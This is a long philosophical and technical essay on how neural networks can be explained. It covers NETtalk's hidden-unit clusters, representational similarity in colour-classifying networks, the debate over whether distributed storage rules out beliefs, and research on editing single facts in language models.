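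Researchers who regard thinking as symbol processing write the competence model first and expect the system to draw on explicit or tacit knowledge of it. DECtalk's programmers worked this way, and had the rules before they had the program. According to Clark, connectionists usually accept that such rules describe an idealised part of a network's behaviour, but deny that the network behaves as it does because it holds the rules in some form. He contrasts this with what he calls a rogue model, in which a second system, or a second aspect of the same one, does hold the rules.

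In his 1993 book *Associative Engines*, Clark described what this meant for research method. Green (1994), a psychologist who reviewed the book, says the method reverses the usual order. The classical researcher begins with abstract principles, as Noam Chomsky's followers do in linguistics, and then looks for mechanisms that could implement them. The connectionist assumes no principles, trains a network on examples of the behaviour, and then uses cluster analysis and similar tools to find the principles that describe what the network does. In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark says that making a symbolic competence theory "both the starting point and explanatory core" of cognitive science rests on illegitimate assumptions.

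This answers the common complaint that a network can copy a behaviour without explaining it. On Clark's view, the working network still needs explaining, and the higher-level account from the analysis explains it. He wrote that a fully interpreted cluster analysis is the closest thing connectionists have to a classical competence theory. The comparison is apt in one respect, because a competence model identifies what a whole class of procedures have in common, and NETtalk's tree does roughly the same for a class of networks with different weights. As with the sonar networks, a list of one network's weights cannot show what the class has in common.

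Clark did not think a tree was the whole explanation. According to Green, he warned that statistical analyses miss important facts about how a network changes over time. Green himself objects to the bottom of the scheme, asking why anyone who isn't already a connectionist should assume that the mechanism is a neural network. This objection doesn't apply to explaining how NETtalk works, but it matters for explaining how people read. Sejnowski and Rosenberg thought NETtalk was too simple a model of learning to read, because children can already talk when they begin, while the network starts with no knowledge of words.

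In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (1994) likes Clark's book but complains that it makes claims about representation in almost every chapter without explaining what Clark means by the word. Stich asks when in training a pattern of hidden activity begins to represent something, whether it represents its object better as the network's score improves, and what it would mean for the pattern to misrepresent. He mentions the philosopher William Ramsey's suspicion that talk of representation explains nothing in connectionism. Stich does not commit himself to this view, but he says that Clark's claims are nearly impossible to assess until someone answers such questions. He also calls it a scandal that so many connectionists ignore rival symbolic programs, some of which learned to recognise patterns about as accurately as networks did and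 much faster.

NETtalk shows why the question about misrepresentation matters. Suppose the network pronounces the vowel of "bit" as the vowel of "beat". The error may have arisen in the hidden layer, if its activity was in the wrong region and the later weights processed it correctly, or in the later weights, if the hidden activity was in the right region. Saying that the hidden layer misrepresented the vowel would help only in the first case. Rosenberg left the network's wrong answers out of his averages (he says including them made little difference), so his tree does not distinguish between the two cases.

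### Clusters without a network

The cognitive scientists Steven Finch and Nick Chater raised a different objection. Thornton (1994) describes their work in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*. The psychologist Jeffrey Elman had trained a network to predict the next word in a sentence and found, by cluster analysis, that its hidden activity grouped words by grammar and meaning. Finch and Chater obtained similar groups, in some cases better ones, without training a network. They counted which words tended to appear near which others in a large body of text from online discussion groups, then clustered the words that had similar neighbours.

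Thornton concludes that cluster analyses like Elman's describe the statistics of the text on which the networks were trained and "do not primarily tell us anything about the networks in question". If so, Clark's higher-level account is an account of English that did not require the network.

Finch and Chater's result concerned Elman's type of network, but Rosenberg had already found something similar for NETtalk. He was puzzled that vowels were arranged by tongue position when nothing in his network's input or output encoded it, so he counted how often each of ten vowels has each spelling in the dictionary. He found that vowels made with similar tongue positions tend to share letters. For example, the vowels of "boot" and "book" are both made with the tongue high and towards the back of the mouth, and each is spelled with o about half the time and with u about half the time.

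He then tried to reconstruct the standard chart of tongue positions from three kinds of data. The table gives the correlation between the reconstructed and true positions, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Data | Front-to-back position | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activity | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| The network's errors | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Spelling frequencies | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The spellings alone predict a vowel's front-to-back position almost as well as the hidden units do. They predict height less well. Rosenberg suggested that a network must combine several letters to get height right, and he predicted that networks with a one-letter window would have the same weakness. But high correlations are easy to get with only ten vowels and three or four fitted factors, and the results for errors and for height from spelling were not statistically significant.

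Thornton is right that the data explain a good deal. Three networks with different weights ended up with similar trees, and the natural explanation is that all three learned from the same words. But a count of spellings in the training data cannot show that a particular network has learned the pattern in them, because the count would be the same if the network had learned nothing. The tree for a trained network is evidence about that network if an untrained one would not give the same tree.

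This proviso matters because even random weights tend to turn similar inputs into similar hidden activity. In English, vowels usually have consonants next to them, so the average window around one vowel resembles the average window around another. This resemblance alone could produce some of the division between vowels and consonants, even without training. Drawing the tree for a network with its initial random weights would test this, but neither of the two 1987 NETtalk papers reports such a tree.

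### Does the network use its clusters?

Even if training produced the clusters, they might have no effect on the output. As in the sonar network, the hidden activity must differ wherever the output does, but this does not show that the grouping affects the output. In Rosenberg's version, each output unit must respond to a single phoneme, and none has to respond to vowels as a group. The vowels might cluster only because their spellings overlap.

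Churchland and Sejnowski describe a second network, which shows that a hidden unit's activity can mislead us about its function. Sidney Lehky and Sejnowski had trained it to work out the curvature of surfaces from shaded images. Its hidden units came to respond best to bars and edges at particular angles, much like certain cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Most neuroscientists assumed that such cells detect the boundaries of objects, but the network's units helped to calculate curvature. Churchland and Sejnowski infer that to know what a unit does, we must also find out where its signals go and what effect they have there.

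The same holds for clusters, and here the weights become useful again. In the example with two hidden units, the vowels average (0.85, 0.15) and the consonants (0.15, 0.8). An output unit with weights of 1 and 1 would receive nearly the same input from the average vowel (1.0) as from the average consonant (0.95). With weights of 1 and −1, it would receive 0.7 and −0.65. Cluster analysis produces the same tree in both cases because it does not use the weights that lead out of the hidden layer.

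Rosenberg looked for signs of the clusters in the network's behaviour. He reasoned that if the clusters mattered, the network should seldom confuse a vowel with a consonant, and should confuse neighbouring vowels more often than distant ones. Both were roughly true, though the network made few errors and the pattern was weaker than in the hidden activity. This is some evidence that the clusters mattered, but any method that works from letters would easily confuse vowels that share spellings, so the spellings could have caused the clusters and the errors separately.

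A more direct test would change the hidden activity without changing the input. An investigator could present a word with the vowel of "bit" in the middle of the window, shift the 80 activations by the difference from the "bit" average to the "beat" average, and calculate the output. If the network uses the arrangement, the output should change to the vowel of "beat", and a shift of the same size in a random direction should usually not do this. A shift from the vowel average to the consonant average should likewise produce consonants. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's damage experiments do not settle the question because they disturbed all the weights at random, without singling out any cluster.

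Clark's proposal about method holds up fairly well against the objections. Rosenberg found a link between vowel spelling and tongue position, which he believed nobody had described before, by first training a network and then trying to understand it. Finch and Chater showed that a researcher can sometimes find such regularities without a network, but they did not show that training one first is useless.

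His claim that the resulting account is what explains the network's behavior needs more support than NETtalk gives it. The tree identifies an arrangement that differently weighted networks share, but without a test like the one above, we do not know that this arrangement produces the pronunciations. The tree also falls short of a competence model because it places c pronounced as k and c pronounced as s at different points without indicating which pronunciation applies in "cell". The rule about e, i and y determines which one applies, as do the 18,629 parameters.

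## Colour networks with different weights and similar representations

Two networks can have different weights and still behave identically. For example, if we swap the two hidden units in the nine-number network that detects when exactly one input is on, along with all the weights into and out of them, the parameters change from 1, 1, 0.5; 1, 1, 1.5; 1, −1, 0.5 to 1, 1, 1.5; 1, 1, 0.5; −1, 1, 0.5. The network moves to a different point in weight space but gives the same output for every input. Halfway between the two points, however, both weights into the output unit are 0, so the output unit of a network there would never fire.

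We can list H hidden units in H! orders (H × (H − 1) × … × 1), and each order gives a different list of weights for the same behaviour. Four units have 24 orders, and NETtalk's 80 have about 7 × 10^118. In *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) describe more equivalent lists for networks whose hidden units use the tanh function, which gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs. Reversing the sign of every weight into and out of such a unit leaves the network's output unchanged. This brings the total to 2^H × H! equivalent lists, or about 3.7 billion for ten hidden units.

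### What the lists have in common

These duplicates suggest an argument against explaining a network by its weights alone. If many lists of weights produce the same behaviour in the same way, they should share one explanation. The values differ from list to list, so they cannot be that explanation.

Swapped units alone do not make the argument convincing, because someone who favours the weights can reply that the explanation is the wiring diagram with a number on each connection, which stays the same whichever unit we list first. Reed and Marks report a theorem by the mathematician Héctor Sussmann that supports this reply. If two tanh networks, each with one hidden layer and no superfluous units, give the same output for every input, their weights can differ only by swaps and changes of sign.

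But networks trained from different random starting weights rarely give the same outputs on every possible input. Their outputs match on most tested inputs. The theorem does not cover partial matches, so the networks' weights may differ in ways that reordering cannot remove.

Someone who defends explanation by weights alone can still look for a property that the different lists share. In the small network, a hidden unit with weights w1 and w2 and threshold t detects "at least one" when t is at least 0 and both weights exceed t. It detects "both" when neither weight exceeds t but their sum does. These conditions involve only parameters, and infinitely many lists satisfy them.

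The reply therefore works here, but it describes groups of weights instead of particular values. To find the right conditions, we also had to work out what each unit does when one input is on and when both are. And the conditions do not fit the other network for this task, in which one hidden unit fires for x1 without x2 and the other for x2 without x1. Researchers have to find out case by case whether a large network's weights have a comparable shared property.

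### Fodor and Lepore's challenge

Churchland looked for the common factor in activation space instead. In 1992 Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked how he could compare two such spaces. He had said that concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions in the same space, but different networks may have different numbers of hidden units, and their units may respond to different things. In a passage quoted in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998), Fodor and Lepore argue that two spaces are the same only if their dimensions have the same meaning. Deciding whether they do requires an account of sameness of meaning, which Churchland's theory was supposed to replace.

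Laakso and Cottrell answer that the dimensions need not match, because only the distances between points matter. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the same inputs through both networks and record the hidden activations.
2. Within each network, calculate the distance between every pair of points.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

Suppose one network has two hidden units and places red at (0.1, 0.1), yellow at (0.1, 0.4) and blue at (0.5, 0.1). The distances are 0.3 from red to yellow, 0.4 from red to blue and 0.5 from yellow to blue. Another network has three hidden units and places the same colours at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.2, 0.8) and (0.2, 1, 0.2), so the corresponding distances are 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The correlation between the two sets of distances is 1, although no unit in one network corresponds to a particular unit in the other. Swapping hidden units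 doesn't change the correlation.

### The colour experiments

Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data recorded how much light each sample reflected at 61 wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres. In their first experiment, they kept 12 of these readings and presented them in three ways: as 12 plain numbers, as 96 binary digits, or as 60 numbers that spread each reading over five input units. A fourth encoding left out the readings and gave only the sample's position in the list, so that sample 345 became 0.3, 0.4, 0.5. The list was sorted by colour, so a sample's position still gave some information about its colour. Laakso and Cottrell compared the encodings to species with different sense organs.

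For each encoding they trained five networks with three hidden units, each starting from different random weights. In a second experiment they used all 61 readings or a version of the list positions, and varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. The table gives the correlations between distances for the other networks.

| Comparison | Correlation |
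|---|---|
| Three hidden units, same encoding, different starting weights | above 0.87 |
| Three hidden units, different encodings of the light | above 0.8 |
| 3 to 10 hidden units, all using light readings | 0.93 on average |
| 3 to 10 hidden units, all using list positions | 0.93 on average |
| Light readings against list positions, second experiment | about 0.3 |
| Hidden layer against its own input, light readings | 0.23 on average |
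| Hidden layer against its own input, list positions | 0.33 on average |

NETtalk's clusters had looked similar from one network to another, and these experiments measured that kind of similarity. The correlations between the arrangement of the hidden layers and that of their inputs were low, so the hidden layers did not simply copy their inputs' arrangement.

The evidence about different "species" is weaker. Two of the three encodings of the light were almost perfectly correlated before training, so it is not very surprising that networks using them agreed. Networks using light readings and networks using list positions, whose inputs had the least in common, correlated at only about 0.3 in the second experiment. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training. It may also mean that networks can learn the same colour labels while arranging the colours differently.

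Churchland welcomed the work as a decisive answer to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that he had confused two kinds of space. The dimensions of a neural space are the activity levels of neurons, while those of a semantic space are properties such as hardness or weight. Showing that two brains are in similar states therefore does not show that the states mean similar things. Suppose two people agree on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one also thinks that rocks are alive. Their concepts of a rock match on those three dimensions, but we might well deny that the concepts are similar.

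They also doubt that similarity of meaning would be useful even if we could measure it. Being comatose on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but if Nixon were only comatose, "Nixon is dead" would still be false.

These are good objections to a theory of meaning, but they are weaker objections to using activation space to explain behaviour. Fodor and Lepore say that Churchland actually answered the question of how brains with different numbers of neurons can be in similar states, which they compare to the question of how jets and diesels can both be engines. Why differently weighted networks sort colours alike is just that sort of question, and we can answer it without deciding what the hidden activity means.

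### What a high correlation can hide

A more important weakness of the measure here is that two networks will have correlated distances if both keep the members of each category close together and the categories far apart, even if they arrange the categories quite differently. Townsend (2023) tested for this in *Representation in Neural Networks*, a philosophy thesis from the University of Adelaide. Townsend first repeated Laakso and Cottrell's experiments, with consistent results, then trained new networks and compared them twice, once using the distances between all the points and once using only the distances between the average points for each category.

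| Task | Hidden units | All points | Category averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people's faces | 80 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 15 people's faces | 80 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 10 people's faces | 5 to 25 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 15 people's faces | 5 to 25 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Five hues | 2 to 25 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The smaller face networks recognised people accurately, and by Laakso and Cottrell's measure they were fairly similar. But two people whose averages were close together in one network might have averages far apart in another. These networks were alike only in keeping different people separate. The colour networks passed the stricter test, so their similarity goes beyond sharing the same categories.

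Townsend used the colour networks to compare three accounts of what hidden activity represents. Shea (2003) argues in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* that clusters of activations carry content, and that prototype structure, where it exists, does not determine that content. Feraz Azhar assigns content to whole regions of activation space, which he defines by the outputs they lead to. The Adelaide philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie defend the third account, which is close to Churchland's. It requires the arrangement of the activations to mirror relations among the things they represent.

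To test this, Townsend trained 660 networks to classify colour samples by hue, lightness or saturation. Networks trained on the same task arranged their category averages similarly, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.98. Networks given the same samples but different tasks were much less similar (0.07 to 0.57, using all the points). Townsend then compared the averages with the Munsell system, a standard chart of colours as people judge them, which places hues around a circle and lightness along a line. The correlations were between 0.89 and 0.97. Training supplied only the labels, with no information about which hues are neighbours.

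Townsend concludes that an account based on resemblance explains more than one that ignores the relations between clusters. It does describe more, but the arrangement of the average inputs for each category already correlated with the hidden-layer arrangement at 0.76 to 0.88, so much of the order may come from the light itself. Townsend also says that the networks do not explicitly use these relations when they classify a colour. Shea could therefore accept all the results and still deny that the arrangement helps to explain the sorting. The small face networks support Shea's view, because they sorted faces well without sharing an arrangement.

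Two networks may produce closely matching arrangements in different ways. Neuroscientists make the same kind of comparison on brains and call it representational similarity analysis. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed the method in *Representational Similarity Analysis* to relate brain activity, behaviour and computer models. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built two artificial systems known to be different. In one, the similarity of two items depended on the straight-line distance between the inputs, and in the other on the angle between them. The two systems' arrangements were highly correlated for a set of invented birds and bicycles, in which distance and angle happened to be related, but only weakly correlated for invented dogs and aeroplanes, in which they were not. A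 high score may therefore reflect the choice of test items. To find out whether two networks work in the same way, we have to look at the steps between input and hidden layer, which the weights determine in a trained network.

### Do the weights represent anything?

In *How do Connectionist Networks Compute?*, O'Brien and Opie (2005) make the best philosophical case for giving the weights a larger role. They accept that patterns of hidden activity represent colours, but point out that these patterns are "the products, not the source, of processing". The weights into the hidden layer produce the whole partition, so an explanation that starts from the partition leaves out how the network made it.

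O'Brien and Opie define computation as a causal process shaped by what its representations are about, so they have to show that the weights represent something as well as cause the partition. William Ramsey argued in 1997 that there is no reason to think they do. A rule in a symbolic program is often a separate item that controls a particular step, whereas the weights in a trained network together hold everything it has learned, and no single weight corresponds to a particular command.

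O'Brien and Opie first looked for a simple similarity between weights. They trained 20 networks on Laakso and Cottrell's colour task and correlated the weights into the hidden layer for all 190 pairs of networks. The correlations were scattered around zero. This is weak evidence that the weights have nothing in common, because such a correlation depends on the order in which the hidden units are listed. For example, the second network for the exactly-one-input task can have incoming weights of 1, −1 and −1, 1. Listing its units in the other order gives a correlation of −1 with the original list, although the network is the same.

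They then examined what they call fan-ins, the sets of weights into each hidden unit. Each fan-in in these networks has 61 weights, one for each wavelength. For this they used networks with three hidden units and a simpler task, with about 25 samples each of red, green and blue. When they drew the fan-ins of a typical network as curves, each curve looked like the average spectrum of one of the colours. In one fan-in, for example, the weights were high at the wavelengths that red samples reflect strongly and low at the others. O'Brien and Opie call this a structural resemblance, meaning that relations among the weights mirror relations among the amounts of light at different wavelengths. A mercury thermometer represents temperature in a similar way, since differences in column length correspond to differences in temperature.

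The resemblance also helps to explain how the network works. A hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs, so it responds strongly to light that is bright where its weights are high. Suppose there were only three bands of light, and a typical red sample reflected 0.1 of the blue light, 0.2 of the green and 0.9 of the red. A unit with those numbers as weights would receive a total input of 0.86 from the red sample, but only 0.22 from a blue sample that reflected 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1.

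This answers Ramsey, at least for this network, because the fan-ins have separate functions even though single weights do not. It also gives the defender of weights the kind of shared property that the argument from duplicates required. The statement "For each colour, some hidden unit has a fan-in shaped like that colour's average spectrum" is about weights and stays true when we swap the units. But this explanation needs more than the weights, since it depends on the colour samples and their labels, and it describes groups of 61 weights without giving their exact values.

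However, the pattern does not seem to be general. O'Brien and Opie show it in one network, which had as many hidden units as colours. Townsend, whose thesis they supervised, looked for it in networks that sorted five colours. With five hidden units, some fan-ins resembled an average spectrum and others did not. With two, three, four or 25 hidden units, Townsend found no clear resemblance, and some of the curves were erratic. Yet networks of these sizes classified the five hues with an average accuracy of 99.9%. O'Brien and Opie hold that networks succeed because their weights resemble the task domain, but success evidently does not require single fan-ins to resemble average spectra.

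The three-band example suggests one reason. Suppose a yellow sample reflects 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The unit with red-shaped weights receives 0.98 from it, more than it receives from red itself. A unit with weights of 0, 1 and 0 separates the two colours much better, receiving 0.8 from yellow and 0.2 from red, but its weights look like neither spectrum. Training favours weights that separate the categories, and when categories overlap, those weights may look quite different from the spectrum of any one category.

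Townsend also suggests that the average spectra might be spread across several fan-ins in complicated combinations. In that case, the weights might still have a structure that explains the sorting, but it would not be visible in any one unit's weights. Townsend knows of no general method for finding it.

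## A network that stores sixteen propositions

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained a small network to tell true sentences from false ones. They used it to argue that if human memory works in the same way, people have no beliefs. They took no position on whether memory does work this way, whereas Churchland rejected sentence-like theories of the mind outright.

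### Three animals and seven attributes

The network has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, so it has 68 weights and five biases. Eight of the input units receive a code for an animal and the other eight a code for an attribute. "Dogs have fur", for example, is encoded as 11000011 00001111. Ramsey and colleagues trained the network by back-propagation on ten true sentences and six false ones. They stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. In the table, a dash marks a sentence they left out of the training set.

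| Attribute | Code | Dogs (11000011) | Cats (11001100) | Fish (11110000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 00001111 | true | true | – |
| Paws | 00110011 | true | true | – |
| Fleas | 00111111 | true | true | false |
| Legs | 00111100 | true | – | false |
| Scales | 00110000 | false | – | true |
| Fins | 00001100 | false | false | true |
| Gills | 00000011 | – | false | true |

They report the trained network's answers to two of the five missing sentences. The network correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

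Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network, Network B, in the same way as the first, Network A, but with one more true sentence, "Fish have eggs" (eggs is 11001000). They found that the differences between the two networks' weights were "many and widespread", with no identifiable part for the added sentence. In many symbolic models of memory, by contrast, each stored sentence has its own node, so the part that a new sentence adds can be identified. The comparison between Networks A and B is weaker than it looks because, unless both started from the same random weights, the different starts alone could account for most of the differences, as with NETtalk.

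### From shared weights to no beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues begin with how we ordinarily talk about beliefs. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and nothing else. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel where the butler claims to have stayed is closed, and that the train the butler claims to have taken is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we assume that there is a fact about which one did. The argument then goes roughly like this:

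1. Everyday explanations treat beliefs as separate items, each of which can cause an act or an inference while others stay idle.
2. In Network A, each weight helps to store many sentences, and the storage of each sentence is spread across the network.
3. No part of the network therefore stands for a single sentence, and it makes no sense to ask whether one stored sentence caused an answer.
4. If the best psychological theory of human memory describes a network of this kind, nothing in people plays the role of a belief.
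5. This departs too far from everyday psychology to count as a correction of it, so we should conclude that beliefs do not exist, as chemists concluded about phlogiston.

The word "psychological" in the fourth step excludes networks that merely implement a symbolic memory. Ramsey and colleagues add that many different networks could store "Dogs have fur", and that connectionist theory cannot describe anything they all have in common. Everyday psychology, by contrast, generalises about everyone who believes that dogs have fur.

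### One rule for all seventeen sentences

The input codes weaken the second premise. The code for fleas switches on every unit that the codes for scales, fins and gills do, so these attributes have to share weights. Much of the sharing therefore comes from the designers' choice of code. If each attribute had its own input unit, the weights from the "fur" unit would be used only for sentences about fur.

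The codes also make the task easier. Fur, paws, fleas and legs have at least four 1s each in their codes, while scales, fins and gills have two each. All sixteen answers therefore follow from one rule, that a sentence is true if the animal is a fish or the attribute's code has at least four 1s, but not both. The nine-number network had the same task, and two hidden threshold units are enough for it. Let c be the number of 1s in the attribute's code, and let f be 1 for fish and 0 for the other animals. One hidden unit fires if c + 4f > 3.5, the other fires if c + 4f > 7.5, and the output unit fires if only the first does. For "Dogs have fur" the sum is 4, so only the first hidden unit fires and the output is "true". For "Fish have legs" the sum is 8, so both hidden units fire and the output is "false".

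The rule also gives the right answer for the five missing sentences and for "Fish have eggs", where the sum is 7. A network that followed it could store the seventeenth sentence without changing its weights. It would not hold a separate memory that dogs have fur, just as the nine-number network does not hold a separate memory of each row of its table.

Network A's two reported answers about cats fit the rule, but they would also fit a network that treated cats like dogs. One could test for the rule by giving the network attribute codes that belong to no word and checking whether the number of 1s decides the answer. If it does, the weights hold one regularity from which the sixteen answers follow, rather than sixteen sentences mixed together. That regularity would explain the answers better than a list of beliefs or a list of 73 parameters. Network A would also be a poor model of memory for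 separate facts, and the argument depends on its being a good one.

### Where a belief might be

Several people suggested to Ramsey and colleagues that a belief is a pattern of activity in the hidden units. "Dogs have fur" produces the pattern 21, 75, 73, 12 in Network A's four hidden units. They reply that beliefs last longer than these patterns. Most people who believe that kangaroos are marsupials have believed it for years, though they rarely think about it. A disposition to produce the pattern would last, but they see no way for one such disposition to be active in an inference while another is inactive, as can happen with Clouseau's two beliefs.

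Symbolic theories have trouble with lasting beliefs as well. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that a mind cannot store every lasting belief as a separate sentence. Symbolic theorists therefore assume that it stores a core set of beliefs and treat the rest as dispositions, without explaining how a disposition affects thinking.

Egan objects mainly to the step from the second premise to the third. A representation that is spread over many weights can still cause something, and Ramsey and colleagues give no argument that it can't. She adds that an item can be separate at one level of description even if the structures that make it up are not separate at the level below. Her example is the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which she expects to have no significance of its own in biochemistry. This is a poor example, because biochemists traced the disease to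 a single changed amino acid in the 1950s, but her point about levels does not depend on it.

Andy Clark proposed a test for whether a belief caused an act, which does not require beliefs to be stored in separate parts. As Stich describes it in *Do True Believers Exist?*, a belief caused an act if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. Stich objects that Clouseau may have used his belief about the train to reach a conclusion that he would otherwise have reached from his belief about the hotel. In that case, Clark's test wrongly implies that the belief about the train was not a cause.

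The objection defeats the simple test, but we could also look at the steps before the conclusion. If Clouseau used only his belief about the train, removing his belief about the hotel should leave every step unchanged. Removing his belief about the train should change the steps, even if he reaches the same conclusion. To apply this to a network, an investigator would need a way to remove one belief at a time and a description of what happens between input and output.

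Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel tried to show that representations can be removed one at a time. According to Egan, they described a very simple network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread over the network. Ramsey answered that no part of their model both acts separately and is really spread out.

Network B illustrates both sides of this exchange. Its ninth and tenth input units are on only for eggs, and no other attribute has input units of its own. Changing the eight weights that lead out of these two units therefore cannot affect the other sixteen answers, but it can reverse the answer to "Fish have eggs". We can do this by choosing the weights so that each hidden unit receives the same total as it does for "Fish have fleas", which makes the output the same too, below 0.1. We could add "Fish have eggs" to Network A in the same way, without retraining,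 by matching the totals for "Fish have fins". Ramsey's answer applies here, since these weights are used for every sentence about eggs, and changing them would probably also alter the output for "Dogs have eggs".

Shea resists the argument because he expects clusters of hidden activity to stand for familiar properties, as the vowel and consonant clusters in NETtalk seem to. The clusters would then fit with everyday psychology. This helps more with concepts such as "vowel" than with beliefs, because a cluster that stands for a property is not yet a proposition that could be true or false. Shea also grants that his theory does not extend to conceptual thought.

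### What everyday psychology is committed to

Clark also attacked the first premise. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he held that everyday psychology does not describe inner mechanisms, and that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by assigning it beliefs and desires has them. On this view, no discovery about a network's weights could show that beliefs don't exist. But a robot that looked up its every response in an enormous table would also count as a believer. Clark ruled out such cases by requiring a believer to be able to recognise its own mistakes in applying a concept and to have conscious experiences.

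Stich replies that his cat surely fails the first requirement, though his family would insist that it has beliefs. He adds that philosophers, himself included, have made claims about what ordinary people assume without doing the experiments that would settle the matter. He also isn't convinced that the existence of beliefs depends on those assumptions. On this point he refers to a reply to Clark and the connectionist Paul Smolensky that he was writing with Ted Warfield.

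By then Stich had given up the fifth step of his argument. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about planets that did exist. Stich argues that to show beliefs are more like phlogiston, we would need a theory of what the word "belief" refers to. If a word refers only to things that fit nearly everything a theory says about them, a few mistakes in our theories would mean that most of what science describes does not exist. If fitting very little of the theory is enough, we might as well say that phlogiston exists and is oxygen. Stich came to think that there is no correct theory of reference for such cases, and that the claim that beliefs do not exist is probably neither true nor false.

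The remaining question is whether one item of a network's knowledge can change, or take effect, separately from the rest. This is a question about mechanism and does not depend on the meaning of "belief".

### Editing single facts in language models

Critics in 1990 doubted that such networks could ever handle a few thousand propositions. Language models, which are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, now answer questions about far more. Researchers have tried to change these models' answers one fact at a time.

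In an influential early attempt in 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They recorded its activations on prompts such as one asking where the Space Needle is. They then disturbed the input for the tower's name so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", and restored the recorded activations in one place at a time. Restoring them in the middle layers, at the end of the name, often brought back the answer. Their editing method, ROME, therefore changes one table of weights in a middle layer.

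The simplest version of such an edit shows how it can single out one fact. The table W turns k, a list of activations that stands for the subject, into another list, Wk. To get the list v instead, we add (v − Wk)kᵀ/(k·k) to W. This also shifts the result for another subject, with activations k′, by (v − Wk) times (k·k′)/(k·k). If k is (1, 0), a subject at (0, 1) is unaffected, while a subject at (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the change. ROME refines the formula to reduce the effect on other subjects.

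An edit like this typically changes nearly all of the roughly ten million weights in the table, yet it can leave some other facts unchanged. Whether a change is confined to one fact depends on its direction in weight space, not on how few weights it changes. The third step of the argument does not account for this possibility. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that discovering a hidden but separate way of storing propositions would seriously undermine their case, though they thought their critics had to show that one was likely.

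Successfully editing a fact in one part of a model does not show that the model had stored it there. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that they could predict almost nothing about which layers were best to edit from where restoring activations had the largest effect. They could often change a fact by editing a layer where the tracing had not located it. An edit may therefore override what the model has stored and leave the original in place. The eight weights in Network B could do the same, since they can reverse the answer about eggs whatever the other weights contribute.

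Changing one belief should also change the beliefs that depend on it. Egan notes that if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something. Likewise, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. Roi Cohen, Mor Geva and colleagues tested for such consequences in 2023 and found that the editing methods of the time often failed to produce them, so an edit can change too little as well as too much.

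In 2025, Junfeng Fang and colleagues improved the control of side effects with AlphaEdit, which restricts each edit to directions that leave the results for a large sample of other knowledge unchanged. In the example above, this would mean allowing only changes that have no effect on the subject at (0.6, 0.8). The same year, Wanli Yang and colleagues found that many earlier tests had given the model the correct beginning of the answer while it was still producing the rest. When they tested single edits under more realistic conditions, the success rate was 38.5%, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. After 1,000 edits in a row, the methods they tried failed badly.

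Editors can therefore sometimes change one fact in a network whose weights all help to store many facts, so shared weights alone do not rule out beliefs. To explain an answer by a belief, we would also need a state that we can change on its own, whose consequences change with it, and that affects the steps leading to the answer. A network can meet these conditions for some facts but not others, or meet them only partly, and we cannot tell which just from knowing that its storage is distributed.

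## A logic network in which rules were found

A group at the University of Alberta looked for rules inside a network that judged simple logical arguments, which Ramsey, Stich and Garon did not do with their sixteen-sentence network. The group found a rule that nearly matches one in logic textbooks. This result bears on a 1988 dispute about whether a symbolic description of a network could ever be exact.

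### Compiled programs and classical mechanics

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) accept that the brain might be a network but deny that this would matter much to psychology. They argue that the world has causal structure at many levels, from quarks through rocks to galaxies, and that the account at one level may differ greatly from the account at the next. Psychology studies the level at which states represent things. They compare a theory of that level to a computer manual that describes the operations available to the user rather than the circuits. If thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, then a network that thinks is the hardware for a symbolic system. Connectionists agree that networks can implement such systems.

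Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, rejected this picture, which he compared to compiling a program. A compiler translates a program into low-level instructions, and the original program remains an exact account of what the computer does. Smolensky thought that rules relate to networks more as classical mechanics relates to quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics predicts the path of a thrown ball very well, but it is an approximation, and we need quantum mechanics to explain when it works. In a network, the exact laws are equations for the units' activations, with the weights as coefficients. A concept such as "cat" corresponds to a pattern over many units, and we can usually calculate only roughly how such patterns affect each other. He called the activations of single units subsymbols, because it takes many of them to represent what one symbol does. Fodor and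 Pylyshyn replied that subsymbols still represent things and merely "slice them thinner".

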